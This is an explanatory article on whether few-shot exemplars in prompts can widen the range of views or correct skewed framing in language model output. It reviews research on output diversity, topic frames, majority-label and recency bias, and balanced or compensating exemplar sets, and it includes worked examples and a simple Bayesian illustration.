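# Few-shot exemplars as a remedy for narrow or skewed perspectives in language model output

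## What exemplars are, and what makes generated text narrow or skewed

An exemplar is a worked example in a prompt that shows a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, how to respond. Research papers also call it a demonstration or a few-shot example. Most people use exemplars to get answers in the right format, but some hope that a few well-chosen ones could also draw out a wider or fairer range of views. On contested subjects, language models often repeat the same few views or give one view most of the space.

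### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "Immigration is good for the", "economy" might have a probability of 0.6 and "country" 0.2, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The model picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs. A prompt can therefore be treated as fixing a probability distribution over whole answers, with each answer a single draw from it.

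Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how the model samples each token. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. Both settings act on tokens rather than views, so the wording of a text can vary a good deal while its argument stays the same.

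Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers behind these probabilities. A long first stage consists of predicting the next word in a mass of human writing. Post-training follows, and includes instruction tuning and learning from human preferences. Prompting changes none of the weights. A model nevertheless adjusts to material in its prompt, and researchers call this in-context learning. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the practice widely known. Zero-shot prompting uses no exemplar, one-shot prompting uses one, few-shot prompting a handful, and many-shot prompting dozens to thousands. This few-shot prompt has three:

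> Topic: a new airport runway
> Opening sentence: The runway would bring two thousand jobs to the towns around it.
>
> Topic: a new airport runway
> Opening sentence: Night flights would cost thousands of families their sleep.
>
> Topic: a new airport runway
> Opening sentence: A court would have to decide whether the airport may build on protected land.
>
> Topic: immigration
> Opening sentence:

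The prompt breaks off where the model should continue. Without exemplars, the last request would draw on the model's prior, which is the distribution of outputs the model produces for a task before it sees any exemplars. The three exemplars shift that distribution through several features at once. The sentences consider the runway from different perspectives, which is the feature that a user who wants varied output wants the model to pick up. They are also roughly the same length and are all built around the word "would". Nothing in the prompt indicates which of these features matters.

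### Topic frames

The runway sentences share a topic but differ in topic frame, the aspect under which a text presents its topic. The first uses an economic frame, the second a health frame and the third a legal one. *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media* (Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens, 2021) labelled tweets about immigration with 14 general policy frames, including economic, crime and punishment, security and defence, and cultural identity. It added 11 frames specific to immigration, which portray immigrants as victims, heroes or threats. A single tweet could carry several frames. Sorting texts this way is hard even for people. Agreement between two trained annotators on the tweets they both labelled was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, so any count of frames has some noise even when people do the labelling.

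A frame is easy to confuse with a stance, which is a position for or against something. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) label one short text with both in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, a review that draws on 227 papers. The text's writer argues that criminals would get guns despite a federal ban and that the ban would only lead to innocent deaths. The topic is gun policy, the frame is crime and security, and the stance is in favour of guns. An opponent of guns could use the same frame by arguing that a ban would prevent shootings.

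Certain frames tend to occur with certain stances. In the immigration coverage that *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025) examines, right-leaning publishers focus more on immigrants as an economic burden or a threat to national security, while publishers on the left and in the centre put more weight on the humanitarian crisis. A collection of texts that is heavy on one frame may therefore also lean politically, but using each frame equally often would not guarantee as many texts for a position as against it.

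The "framing effect" in psychology is different from topic framing. People may judge a policy differently after reading that two-thirds of voters favour it than after reading that one-third oppose it, though the two statements are equivalent if no voters are undecided. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, calls such pairs equivalence frames and distinguishes them from emphasis frames, which highlight different aspects of an issue. Topic frames are emphasis frames. In a language model, the framing effect is a change in the answer caused by the wording of the question, whereas a topic frame is a feature of a text, whether an exemplar or an answer.

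### Narrow output and skewed output

Output is narrow if it covers few of the views or frames found in a stated reference, such as human writing on the topic. It is skewed if the proportions of views or frames differ from a stated target. The two often occur together, so they are easy to treat as one fault.

Suppose someone asks each of two models for 100 short texts on immigration and sorts the texts by their main frame. The table gives invented results for both models, along with two possible targets: an equal split and a distribution of human writing, which is also invented.

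| Frame | Model A | Model B | Uniform target | Human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 70 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Legal | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Security | 8 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Humanitarian | 2 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

Coverage, the share of frames in the reference set that appear at least once in the output, measures narrowness. Model A produces all four frames, so its coverage is 100%, while Model B misses one and has a coverage of 75%.

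For skew a common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For Model A and the uniform target, this is ½ (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.17 + 0.23) = 0.45, so 45 of the 100 texts would have to change frame to match the target. Against the human distribution, the same texts score ½ (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.13) = 0.30. Which target is right is disputed. Model B is narrower than Model A but less skewed on either target, scoring 0.25 against the uniform target and 0.15 against the human distribution.

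A practical weakness of coverage is that it depends on how many texts one collects. If each text from Model A has a 2% chance of containing the humanitarian frame, the probability that none of ten texts contains it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A user who asks ten times will therefore usually see a narrower range of frames than a researcher who asks a hundred times.

Real output shows the same separation between the two faults. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Given only the question, the models supported the debate's proposition in 56.1% of essays on two-sided questions, against 49.7% for the human writers. Then the researchers asked each model for a whole set of essays that differed as widely as possible. Support fell to 49.6%, almost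 exactly the human figure. Yet a typical model still reached only 50 to 55% of the distinct main arguments in the human essays. The lean towards one side had gone and about half of the human arguments were still missing. (Coverage of a human reference also gives no credit for novelty. Roughly 40 to 52% of the main arguments in these varied sets matched nothing that the human writers had said, so the models were not simply short of material.)

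### Range within one answer and across many

Output can have range within a single answer or across many answers. A model could answer every question about immigration with nearly the same essay, which covers all four frames. Each reader would see the full range, but the essays would barely differ. Another model could write essays that each use only one frame, such as the economic or the humanitarian. The collection would then have range, but someone who read one essay wouldn't see it. A method that improves one kind of range may do nothing for the other. Asking for "several perspectives", for example, is aimed at range within an answer and may well produce the same perspectives every time.

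The distinction can change a study's apparent findings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 750 responses from 15 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time". A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The paper measured the spread with an effective number, which counts categories but gives rare ones little weight. Three equally common metaphors score 3, but if one of the three dominates, the score is not much above 1. (Model A in the table scores 2.3, although all four of its frames occur.) The effective number of metaphors across all responses was 6.23. Most of this apparent variety came from 132 responses that listed several metaphors instead of giving one, and most of those responses came from five of the models. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number dropped to 1.86 and the river's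 share rose to 85.1%.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes two ways that answers can lack range. Repeated samples from one model can converge on the same ideas, and models that different developers trained independently can give similar answers. In the second case, switching to another product may not help a user who wants to escape a narrow answer. Kim and colleagues found that 65.3% of human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of model arguments when the researchers took one representative argument from each of the five models.

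### Evidence that the problem exists

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) call this narrowing "generative monoculture". It occurs when a chosen attribute of the text, such as sentiment, varies less in a model's output than in the human-written source data for the same task, according to a chosen measure of spread, such as entropy.

The study's main test used 742 books from the website Goodreads, with ten human reviews each. Five models wrote up to ten reviews of every book, and a classifier labelled each human and generated review as positive or negative. The human reviews were all positive for 2.8% of books. For Llama-2, an open model from Meta that had not gone through post-training, the figure was 5.9%. It was 44.7% for Vicuna-13b, which developers made by training Llama-2 on example conversations, and 82.1% for Llama-2-chat, which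 was also trained on human preferences. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it was 100%. This pattern suggests that post-training is a cause of the uniformly positive reviews.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as a particular named person lowered its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%. At a temperature of 1.5 with no top-p cut-off, only about half of the model's reviews were usable prose.

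These reviews are both narrow and skewed, because their sentiment varies less than it should and is overwhelmingly positive. Lower variety is not always a fault. The same researchers found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 solved programming problems in fewer different ways than people did, but the models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct. The models are now old, and the researchers had to guess that Goodreads reviews were in the training data. Still, they compared the generated reviews directly with human reviews of the same books, and the gap was very large.

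In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) broke 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics into separate factual claims and computed the effective number of distinct claims. Models from 2025 produced substantially more varied claims than those from late 2022, but every model still produced less variety than a modest baseline, the top 40 pages of a Google search on the topic. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones.

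In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which ideas become rarer in model output after post-training. They asked eight families of open models, in many paraphrases, for a one-sentence solution to the climate crisis, and compared versions before and after post-training. The odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained versions than in the smaller untuned ones. Mentions of social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and reform of landlordship less common. Because a one-sentence answer has to leave out nearly everything, these results measure the range of ideas across answers and give little evidence of what a longer answer would include.

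Studies have found different political skews in language model output. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise news articles and found a pervasive drift towards centrist framing. Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write news articles and found a lean to the left, with neutral content rare even when the opinions supplied to the model were balanced. Both results may be right, because summarising an article leaves less freedom than writing a new one and the two studies measured skew differently. Language models therefore have no single bias that a fixed set of exemplars could cancel.

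The sharpest criticism is that some of this research lacks a human comparison. A widely discussed 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which many models give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues object that it included no human answers to the same prompts. The river, for example, is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might use it just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how similar two answers to one prompt are when their ideas differ, and found that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question. But the Hivemind paper's pairs of answers still passed its threshold for near-sameness two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. The objection about missing human answers has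 less force against the studies of book reviews and newspaper debates, where researchers had human writing on the same subjects to compare with.

Four views have formed about what exemplars do to output of this kind.

- Exemplars widen the range, because they bring into the prompt views that the model would otherwise seldom produce.
- Exemplars correct a skew, provided that the set is balanced, with each label, group, stance or frame appearing equally often.
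- Exemplars narrow the output, because the model imitates their content and form.
- Exemplars leave the underlying bias in place, whatever they do to the answers on the surface.

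## The case that exemplars widen the range of views

A request to "be diverse" doesn't specify what should differ. Ten opinions can vary in wording and tone but rest on the same reason, and such a list arguably meets the request. An exemplar removes this ambiguity by showing a list in which the reasons differ. Supporters of exemplars can also argue that a model's training data contains far more views than its output normally does, so a suitable prompt may be enough to elicit the missing ones.

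Instructions alone seem to do little to widen the range of views. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven chat models 100 open-ended questions from real users. Telling the models to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect on how far apart their opinions were. Yao did not test exemplars, so the study doesn't show whether they work.

### An exemplar with ten opinions

In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested exemplars directly on GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-3. They took 500 statements from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday social norms written by crowdworkers, and 67 claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. For each one, they asked the model for as many opinions as possible from different people, each with a stance (agree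 or disagree) and a reason.

The researchers called this free-form prompting. In a second method, criteria-based prompting, the model also had to name the values behind each opinion before giving the reason. On the statement "It's okay to have privacy", for example, someone who agrees might cite autonomy and someone who disagrees might cite transparency.

The single exemplar was the statement "It's rude to use profanity" with ten opinions, five for and five against. The reasons include etiquette, professionalism, self-expression and artistic freedom. (Two of the five in favour both come down to upbringing, so even this list repeats itself a little.)

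To score a list, the researchers used a separate model to turn each reason into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of reasons:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of reasons and eᵢ is the embedding of reason i. The distance is 0 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Hayati and colleagues call the average distance "semantic diversity".

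*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) reprints GPT-4's scores with and without an exemplar for comparison. On Social-Chem-101, the score with free-form prompting was 0.318 without an exemplar and 0.388 with one. The gap was wider with criteria-based prompting, where the scores were 0.289 and 0.392, and wider still on Change My View, where they were 0.241 and 0.378. Without an exemplar, asking for criteria on Social-Chem-101 went with a slightly lower score than not asking for them. GPT-4 may have needed to see how the criteria were supposed to shape the reasons.

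The gain reflects a wider spread of reasons within each side. GPT-4's overall score is the average of two separate scores, one for the spread among the agreeing reasons and one for the spread among the disagreeing reasons, so it does not measure differences between the two sides. The exemplar's even split between the sides therefore does not explain the gain in any simple way.

More exemplars did not help. Another version of the paper, whose scores differ slightly, compares one exemplar with five. These are its results for criteria-based prompting on Social-Chem-101:

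| Model | One exemplar | Five exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.406 | 0.361 |
| ChatGPT | 0.324 | 0.251 |
| GPT-3 | 0.276 | 0.219 |

Going from one exemplar to five added 40 opinions, but the score fell in all twelve comparisons across the three models, two datasets and two prompting methods. Hayati and colleagues suspect that the models followed five exemplars more closely than one. This narrowing complicates the argument that exemplars widen the range of views.

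Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern on a different task in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They had models from 2023, including chat versions of Llama-2, write Wikipedia-style biographies, and varied the number of real biographies in the prompt. They measured recall, which is roughly the share of real biographies whose embeddings are close to that of at least one generated biography. The chat models' recall rose strongly with more examples, then levelled off.

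The two results are compatible, because recall measures thousands of separate texts, while the score Hayati and colleagues used measures one list at a time. Extra exemplars could plausibly make a collection of texts more varied and each list of opinions more uniform. Biographies also don't argue for a side, so the study provides little evidence about contested subjects.

### Did the exemplar only tell the model how many opinions to write?

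Both the zero-shot and the one-shot prompt ask for "as many as possible" opinions, without giving a number. GPT-4 wrote an average of 9.9 opinions per statement after seeing an exemplar with ten, and 6.8 without it, so it very probably copied the count. If length alone raises a list's score, the instruction "write ten opinions" may have worked just as well as the exemplar.

A longer list of opinions does not in itself raise the average distance between pairs. If a model draws each opinion independently from the same distribution, every pair has the same expected distance, so the expected average is the same for seven opinions as for ten. Yao chose this kind of measure for that reason, and the results show that the number of opinions and their spread can move in opposite directions. When each call gave the model a detailed persona, the number of opinions per question fell from 338 to 204 while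 the average distance between them rose.

But the model can see the earlier opinions in a list as it writes the next, so they are not independent. That could raise the score if the model avoids repeating itself. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compares training texts that a model wrote one per prompt with texts it wrote twenty per prompt. Similarity between the texts was 22 to 28% lower in the batches of twenty. A long list could also lower the score if the model runs out of new opinions. Going from seven opinions to ten is a much smaller change than going from one text to twenty, so the net effect here is hard to guess.

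A later result makes it unlikely that the count explains the whole gain. Ghosh and colleagues, who were building a system that writes news articles from several perspectives, used the same measure and the same two sources of statements. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for six opinions per statement without an exemplar, and it scored 0.466 on Social-Chem-101 and 0.478 on Change My View. The highest one-shot scores in their comparison were 0.392 and 0.378, both from GPT-4. GPT-4o's one-shot scores were 0.355 and 0.376.

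A shorter list therefore scored higher, which counts against the theory that length drives the score. The comparison counts equally against the theory that a model needs an exemplar, because a reworded instruction scored higher than any exemplar. Ghosh and colleagues used only subsets of the data, so some of the difference may come from the choice of statements. Still, their study is the closest thing to a replication on a newer model, and its results suggest that the exemplar contributes little. Adding retrieved documents on the topic to the prompt lowered the score slightly, to 0.441 and 0.448.

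A longer list is more likely to include an uncommon view. A view found in one opinion in ten has a 52% chance of appearing in a list of seven opinions and a 65% chance in a list of ten. But a user could get the same benefit by asking for ten opinions.

Average cosine distance is also a flawed measure, because a list of opinions can evidently score well on it without containing more distinct views. Hayati and colleagues also measured perspective diversity, the share of opinions that introduce at least one new criterion. They had GPT-4 group criteria with similar meanings, so that "joy" and "happiness" counted as one. This share had no linear correlation with average cosine distance on three of four datasets, and a negative one on the fourth, a set of possible hate speech.

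The researchers applied the second measure to prompts that contained no worked exemplar, only the model's own first opinion as a starting point. They asked GPT-4 for 2 to 20 opinions. New perspectives had become rare by the eighth opinion on social norms and by about the eleventh on Change My View. One crowdworker usually came up with fewer distinct perspectives than GPT-4, but two together often matched or exceeded it. These experiments don't show whether an exemplar raises the number of distinct perspectives, which is closer to what most users want to know than the distance between embeddings.

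### Varied phrases and half-written stories

Two other studies put varied material into the prompt, though neither used worked examples in the strict sense. Cox, Abdul and Ooi (2023), in *Prompting a Large Language Model to Generate Diverse Motivational Messages*, asked GPT-4 for 250 short messages to motivate someone to exercise. One prompt contained only the request. Another added an instruction to limit repetition of themes and phrasing. A third supplied 250 phrases of a few words each, such as "homeopathic doses of exercise", for the model to use as inspiration. Researchers on an earlier project had chosen these phrases to differ in meaning and shown them to crowdworkers. The 250 messages the crowdworkers wrote served as the human comparison.

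| Source of the messages | Diversity | Average words per message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple request | 4.13 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4, request to be diverse | 4.29 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4, varied phrases | 5.66 | 18.7 |
| Human writers, varied phrases | 6.90 | 24.0 |

Diversity here is the average Euclidean distance between the embeddings of two messages. Asking the model to be diverse closed about 6% of the diversity gap between the simple prompt and the human writers, while including the phrases closed about 55%. This supports the claim that adding material to the prompt increases diversity more than an instruction does.

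The size of the advantage is less certain. Diversity rises with message length in every row, and a 19-word message has more room to differ from its neighbours than a nine-word one. Some of the variety also came directly from the phrases. Given "vice president of program development", GPT-4 advised readers to seek guidance from vice presidents of program development to improve their fitness routine. The crowdworker with the same phrase ignored it and wrote that 30 minutes of exercise a day can change your life. GPT-4's message is probably less useful, but it scores higher on a distance measure because it is more unusual.

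Ghods, Liu and colleagues went further in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, reporting that the gap in variety between models and people can close completely. The paper is an undated class project whose latest references are from May 2025. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large on stories from Reddit. When several people and several runs of a model responded to the same writing prompt, the human stories were clearly more varied in style and meaning. The researchers then gave the models the first half of each of 100 human short stories and had them write the rest. On measures of meaning, the models' texts were as varied as the human ones. Supplying 30% or 70% of each story instead made no significant difference.

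They explain this as a "cold-start problem". People begin a story from different places, but a model given the same short prompt always begins from the same place. On this account, the models can produce varied stories and need only varied starting points. The researchers also report that adding a source of randomness to the prompt raised diversity as effectively as human-written context, though they left testing random words without any story opening for later work.

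The design makes the result look stronger than it is. In the first experiment, all the stories answered the same prompt. In the second, each text continued a different human story, so the texts were bound to differ in characters, setting and plot even if the model had added very little. Ghods and colleagues note that the results indicate flaws in the similarity metrics more than any general finding about homogenization. The models' stories also still leaned more towards positive sentiment than the human stories, roughly 30% of which were negative.

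### One fixed set or a new set for each call

Each motivational message had its own phrase and each story completion its own opening, whereas for the list of opinions, Hayati and colleagues put the same exemplar about profanity in front of every statement. Changing the context from one text to the next may therefore matter more for range across answers than any feature of a particular exemplar.

Some simple theory supports this. Let E be the exemplar set in the prompt and Y the view that the answer expresses. If the user draws a new set for each call, the entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

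H(Y) = H(Y | E) + I(Y; E)

The first part is the average spread the user would get by keeping one set of exemplars. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which set the user drew. Mutual information is never negative, so redrawing the set gives at least as much spread as an average fixed set, although an unusually good fixed set could still do better.

Suppose that with one exemplar set, 80% of answers use an economic frame and 20% a legal frame, and with another, 80% use a humanitarian frame and 20% a security frame. Either set alone gives an effective number of 1.65 frames, and alternating between them doubles it to 3.3. Alternating would gain nothing if the model ignored the exemplars, so redrawing depends on the model's tendency to follow them closely, which may also explain the poor five-shot scores.

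People who use models to write training data already vary their exemplars. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeating one zero-shot prompt may give limited diversity and that few-shot prompts risk repeating patterns from their examples. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla et al., 2024) cites work in which a continually changing pool of examples made generated code and task prompts more diverse without lowering quality. *Self-Foveate* (2025) draws a new random subset of reference examples each time it retries a failed instruction, mainly to raise the success rate. None of these tasks involves contested opinions, so a direct comparison between a fixed and a redrawn exemplar set on a question such as immigration would be far better evidence.

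Random material is an easy substitute for a pool of exemplars. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes an earlier dataset of short stories whose makers put randomly selected words into each prompt and required the model to combine them. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, measured the effect of random words that the model did not have to use. They placed a random word before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", changed the word for each call, and ran each of 100 requests 100 times. The table gives the median number of distinct items across the 100 runs, for requests without a qualifier such as "popular".

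| Model | Plain request | With a random word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |

The smallest model nearly doubled its range, and the others gained much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still named only 18 different items in 1,000 answers. A string of meaningless letters also produced a significant gain on Gemma, so part of the effect does not depend on the meaning of the added text. These results are weak evidence that randomness can replace human-written context, at least for lists of names.

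Prompt changes that carry meaning appear to widen the range of views more than simpler changes do. In Yao's experiment, giving each call a different one-sentence occupation spread the opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler alternatives, which included a higher temperature. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, varied the language and cultural cues of the prompt on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models. This produced more diverse output than Hayati and colleagues' step-by-step method of asking for more and more opinions. Varied exemplars are presumably changes of this kind, since they also put different content into each call, but neither study tested them.

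Redrawing the exemplars widens the range of views only across separate answers. Wang and colleagues combined the responses from the different prompts to bring that range into one result. A user with a pool of exemplars could do the same, but each question would need several calls to the model.

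## The case that balanced exemplars correct a skew

A model that follows its exemplars closely may copy too much from them, but this also gives the user some control. If a lopsided exemplar set pushes a model's answers to one side, a set with a different mix could push them back. The modest claim is that a balanced set avoids adding a skew of its own, and the more ambitious one is that it removes a skew the model already had. Much of the research only compares balanced sets with lopsided ones, which supports the modest claim but leaves the ambitious one open.

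### Majority-label and recency bias

The idea comes from classification. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four sentences from film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The model then labelled new sentences, half of which were positive. When one label was more common among the exemplars, the model gave that label far too often, which the researchers call majority-label bias. They also found a recency bias towards labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive exemplars followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the new sentences negative. It also leaned strongly towards negative after two positive exemplars followed by two negative ones, so equal counts did not make a set neutral. Reordering the same four exemplars could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

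Some of the skew was present even without exemplars. GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist" when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories with no exemplars in the prompt. The researchers attribute this to a bias toward words that are common in the training data.

Their remedy was calibration rather than balancing. They replaced the new sentence with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and noted the model's probabilities, which in one case were 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. They then divided each label's probability for a real sentence by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the larger result. A sentence that the model scored as 60% positive would be labeled negative, since 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and in tasks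 without a fixed list of answers the researchers adjusted only the first token. It is therefore little use to someone who wants a fairer essay from a chatbot.

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether balanced exemplars reduce social bias. The first test used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain a pronoun and people in different occupations, and the model had to work out whom the pronoun referred to. The right answer fits a gender stereotype in half of the sentences and contradicts one in the other half. The table gives percentage accuracy on the harder, more ambiguous sentences, with 16 exemplars in the prompt.

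| Exemplar set | Answer fits stereotype | Answer contradicts stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| All contradict the stereotype | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |

The balanced set did best, and the set that contradicted every stereotype overshot. Order mattered again, as the gap grew from 8.1 with shuffled exemplars to 13.2 when the stereotypical ones came last and 21.0 when the counter-stereotypical ones came last. Recency bias can't explain the last figure, because ending on counter-stereotypes should have lowered the gap. The comparison also has no zero-shot result, so it shows that a balanced set beats a lopsided one, but not that it beats having no exemplars.

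The second test does include a zero-shot result. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about members of social groups, and for half of them the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. On those questions, eight balanced exemplars raised accuracy from 60.5% to 96.8% and lowered a bias score, where 0 means no bias, from 3.7 to 2.4. On the other half, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 76.0% and the bias score fell from 4.4 to 1.5. This is evidence that the exemplars removed some bias, though the bias was small at the start and most of the improvement was in accuracy.

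A set of counter-stereotypical answers went badly wrong on BBQ. It raised the bias score on the unanswerable questions to 23.6, in the direction of the stereotype, which was nearly as high as the 24.7 from a set of stereotypical answers. Every exemplar in both sets had named a person when the text gave no grounds for it. The model apparently learned to name someone, and its guesses followed the stereotype. A compensating set can therefore fail because the model picks up the wrong feature. (Researchers have also tried compensating sets on occupational stereotypes as part of the argument over whether the underlying bias survives.)

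Later work has identified more biases. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one related to the length of the label and cites earlier work on another that comes from the task's subject area. Other research suggests that newer models are less prone to the original biases. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, repeated the film-review test with every unbalanced mix of four exemplars and found smaller majority-label effects in larger and instruction-tuned models.

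The effect persists. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models from 2024 on medical images and found that the share of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive exemplars. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) still treats majority-label bias as a problem to design around, in a task where 66 to 95% of the past examples share one answer.

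### Ways to select exemplars

Suppose a user wants to pick four exemplars from a large pool of short texts. The main frame is economic in 40% of the texts, legal in 25%, security in 20% and humanitarian in 15%. The mix of frames in the prompt depends on how the user picks the four.

Random selection reproduces the pool's mix on average, but a single draw of four exemplars is seldom close to it. The chance of getting one text per frame is about 7%, and just over half of all draws contain no humanitarian text. Even if a pool has two equally common labels, four random exemplars split evenly only 37.5% of the time.

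Similarity selection converts the user's query and every text in the pool to embeddings, then uses the four texts closest to the query as exemplars. This keeps them relevant. But if the query is about immigrants' wages, most of the closest texts will probably use the economic frame, so the exemplars repeat the query's slant.

Selecting for diversity usually means grouping the pool into clusters of similar embeddings and taking texts from different clusters. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves*, describe a shift from selecting by similarity alone to combining it with criteria such as diversity and uncertainty. Clustering spreads the exemplars across whatever differences the embeddings capture, which may be style or subject matter rather than frame. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis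 with Demonstration Selection*, found that clustering patient records happened to give equal numbers of men and women, but the largest racial group's share of the exemplars was still 75 percentage points above the smallest group's.

To build a balanced set, the user labels every text in the pool and takes the same number from each category. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025), on detecting social bias in text, takes one exemplar for each type of bias in a dataset. Li and colleagues cluster the pool and keep the clusters in which the four combinations of group (such as male or female) and diagnosis (positive or negative) are closest to equal in number. For each new patient, they take an equal number of records from each combination, choosing those most similar to the patient's. Balancing equalises only the features that someone has labelled and chosen to balance. A version that equalised gender and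 race exactly still left an 88-point difference between the largest and smallest ethnic groups.

A compensating set is based on the model's outputs instead of the pool. The user runs the prompt many times without exemplars, sorts the outputs by frame, compares each frame's share with a target, and fills the set with exemplars of the frames that fall short. *DR.GAP* (2025) tries candidate exemplars on a set of development questions, discards those that lower accuracy, and keeps the one that produces the lowest gender-bias score, which avoids the question of composition. This is sensible when a good score exists, but there is no agreed score for the fairness of an essay on immigration.

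### A simple model of prior and exemplars

The size of the correction depends on how firmly the model holds to its prior. A formula from Bayesian statistics gives a rough picture by treating the prior as a number of imaginary exemplars, s, which it adds to the real ones:

output share = (s × prior share + exemplar count) / (s + number of exemplars)

This is only an illustration, not an established law of how language models behave. The table below uses Model A's invented shares from earlier as the prior. The balanced set has one exemplar per frame. The compensating sets leave out the economic frame. For s = 2, the set has one exemplar of each of the other frames, and for s = 40, it has 20 legal, 25 security and 27 humanitarian exemplars.

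| Frame | Prior | Balanced, s = 2 | Balanced, s = 40 | Compensating, s = 2 | Compensating, s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Legal | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Security | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Humanitarian | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The balanced set moves the output towards an equal split without reaching it. With n balanced exemplars, each frame's distance from 25% is multiplied by s/(s + n). The total variation distance from the uniform target starts at 0.45. Four exemplars reduce it to 0.15 for s = 2 but only to 0.41 for s = 40. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 16 exemplars for s = 2 and 320 for s = 40.

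A compensating set can reach the target. Rearranging the formula gives the number of exemplars that each frame needs:

exemplar count = (s + number of exemplars) × target share − s × prior share

A set can't contain fewer than zero exemplars of the most overproduced frame, so in this example it needs at least 1.8 times s exemplars in total, or 72 when s = 40. The method also requires a good estimate of s. If a user gave the same 72 exemplars to a model with s = 2, the economic frame would drop from 70% to about 2%, creating a new skew. The overshoot on WinoBias looks like this kind of mistake.

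Experiments with coin flips offer some support for the formula. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a list of past flips and compared the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip with the prediction of a two-outcome version of the formula. All the models initially leaned towards heads. Telling the models without instruction tuning that the coin was biased did little, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Adding as few as three flips to the prompt brought the probabilities much closer to the target, though even 100 flips did not close the gap completely.

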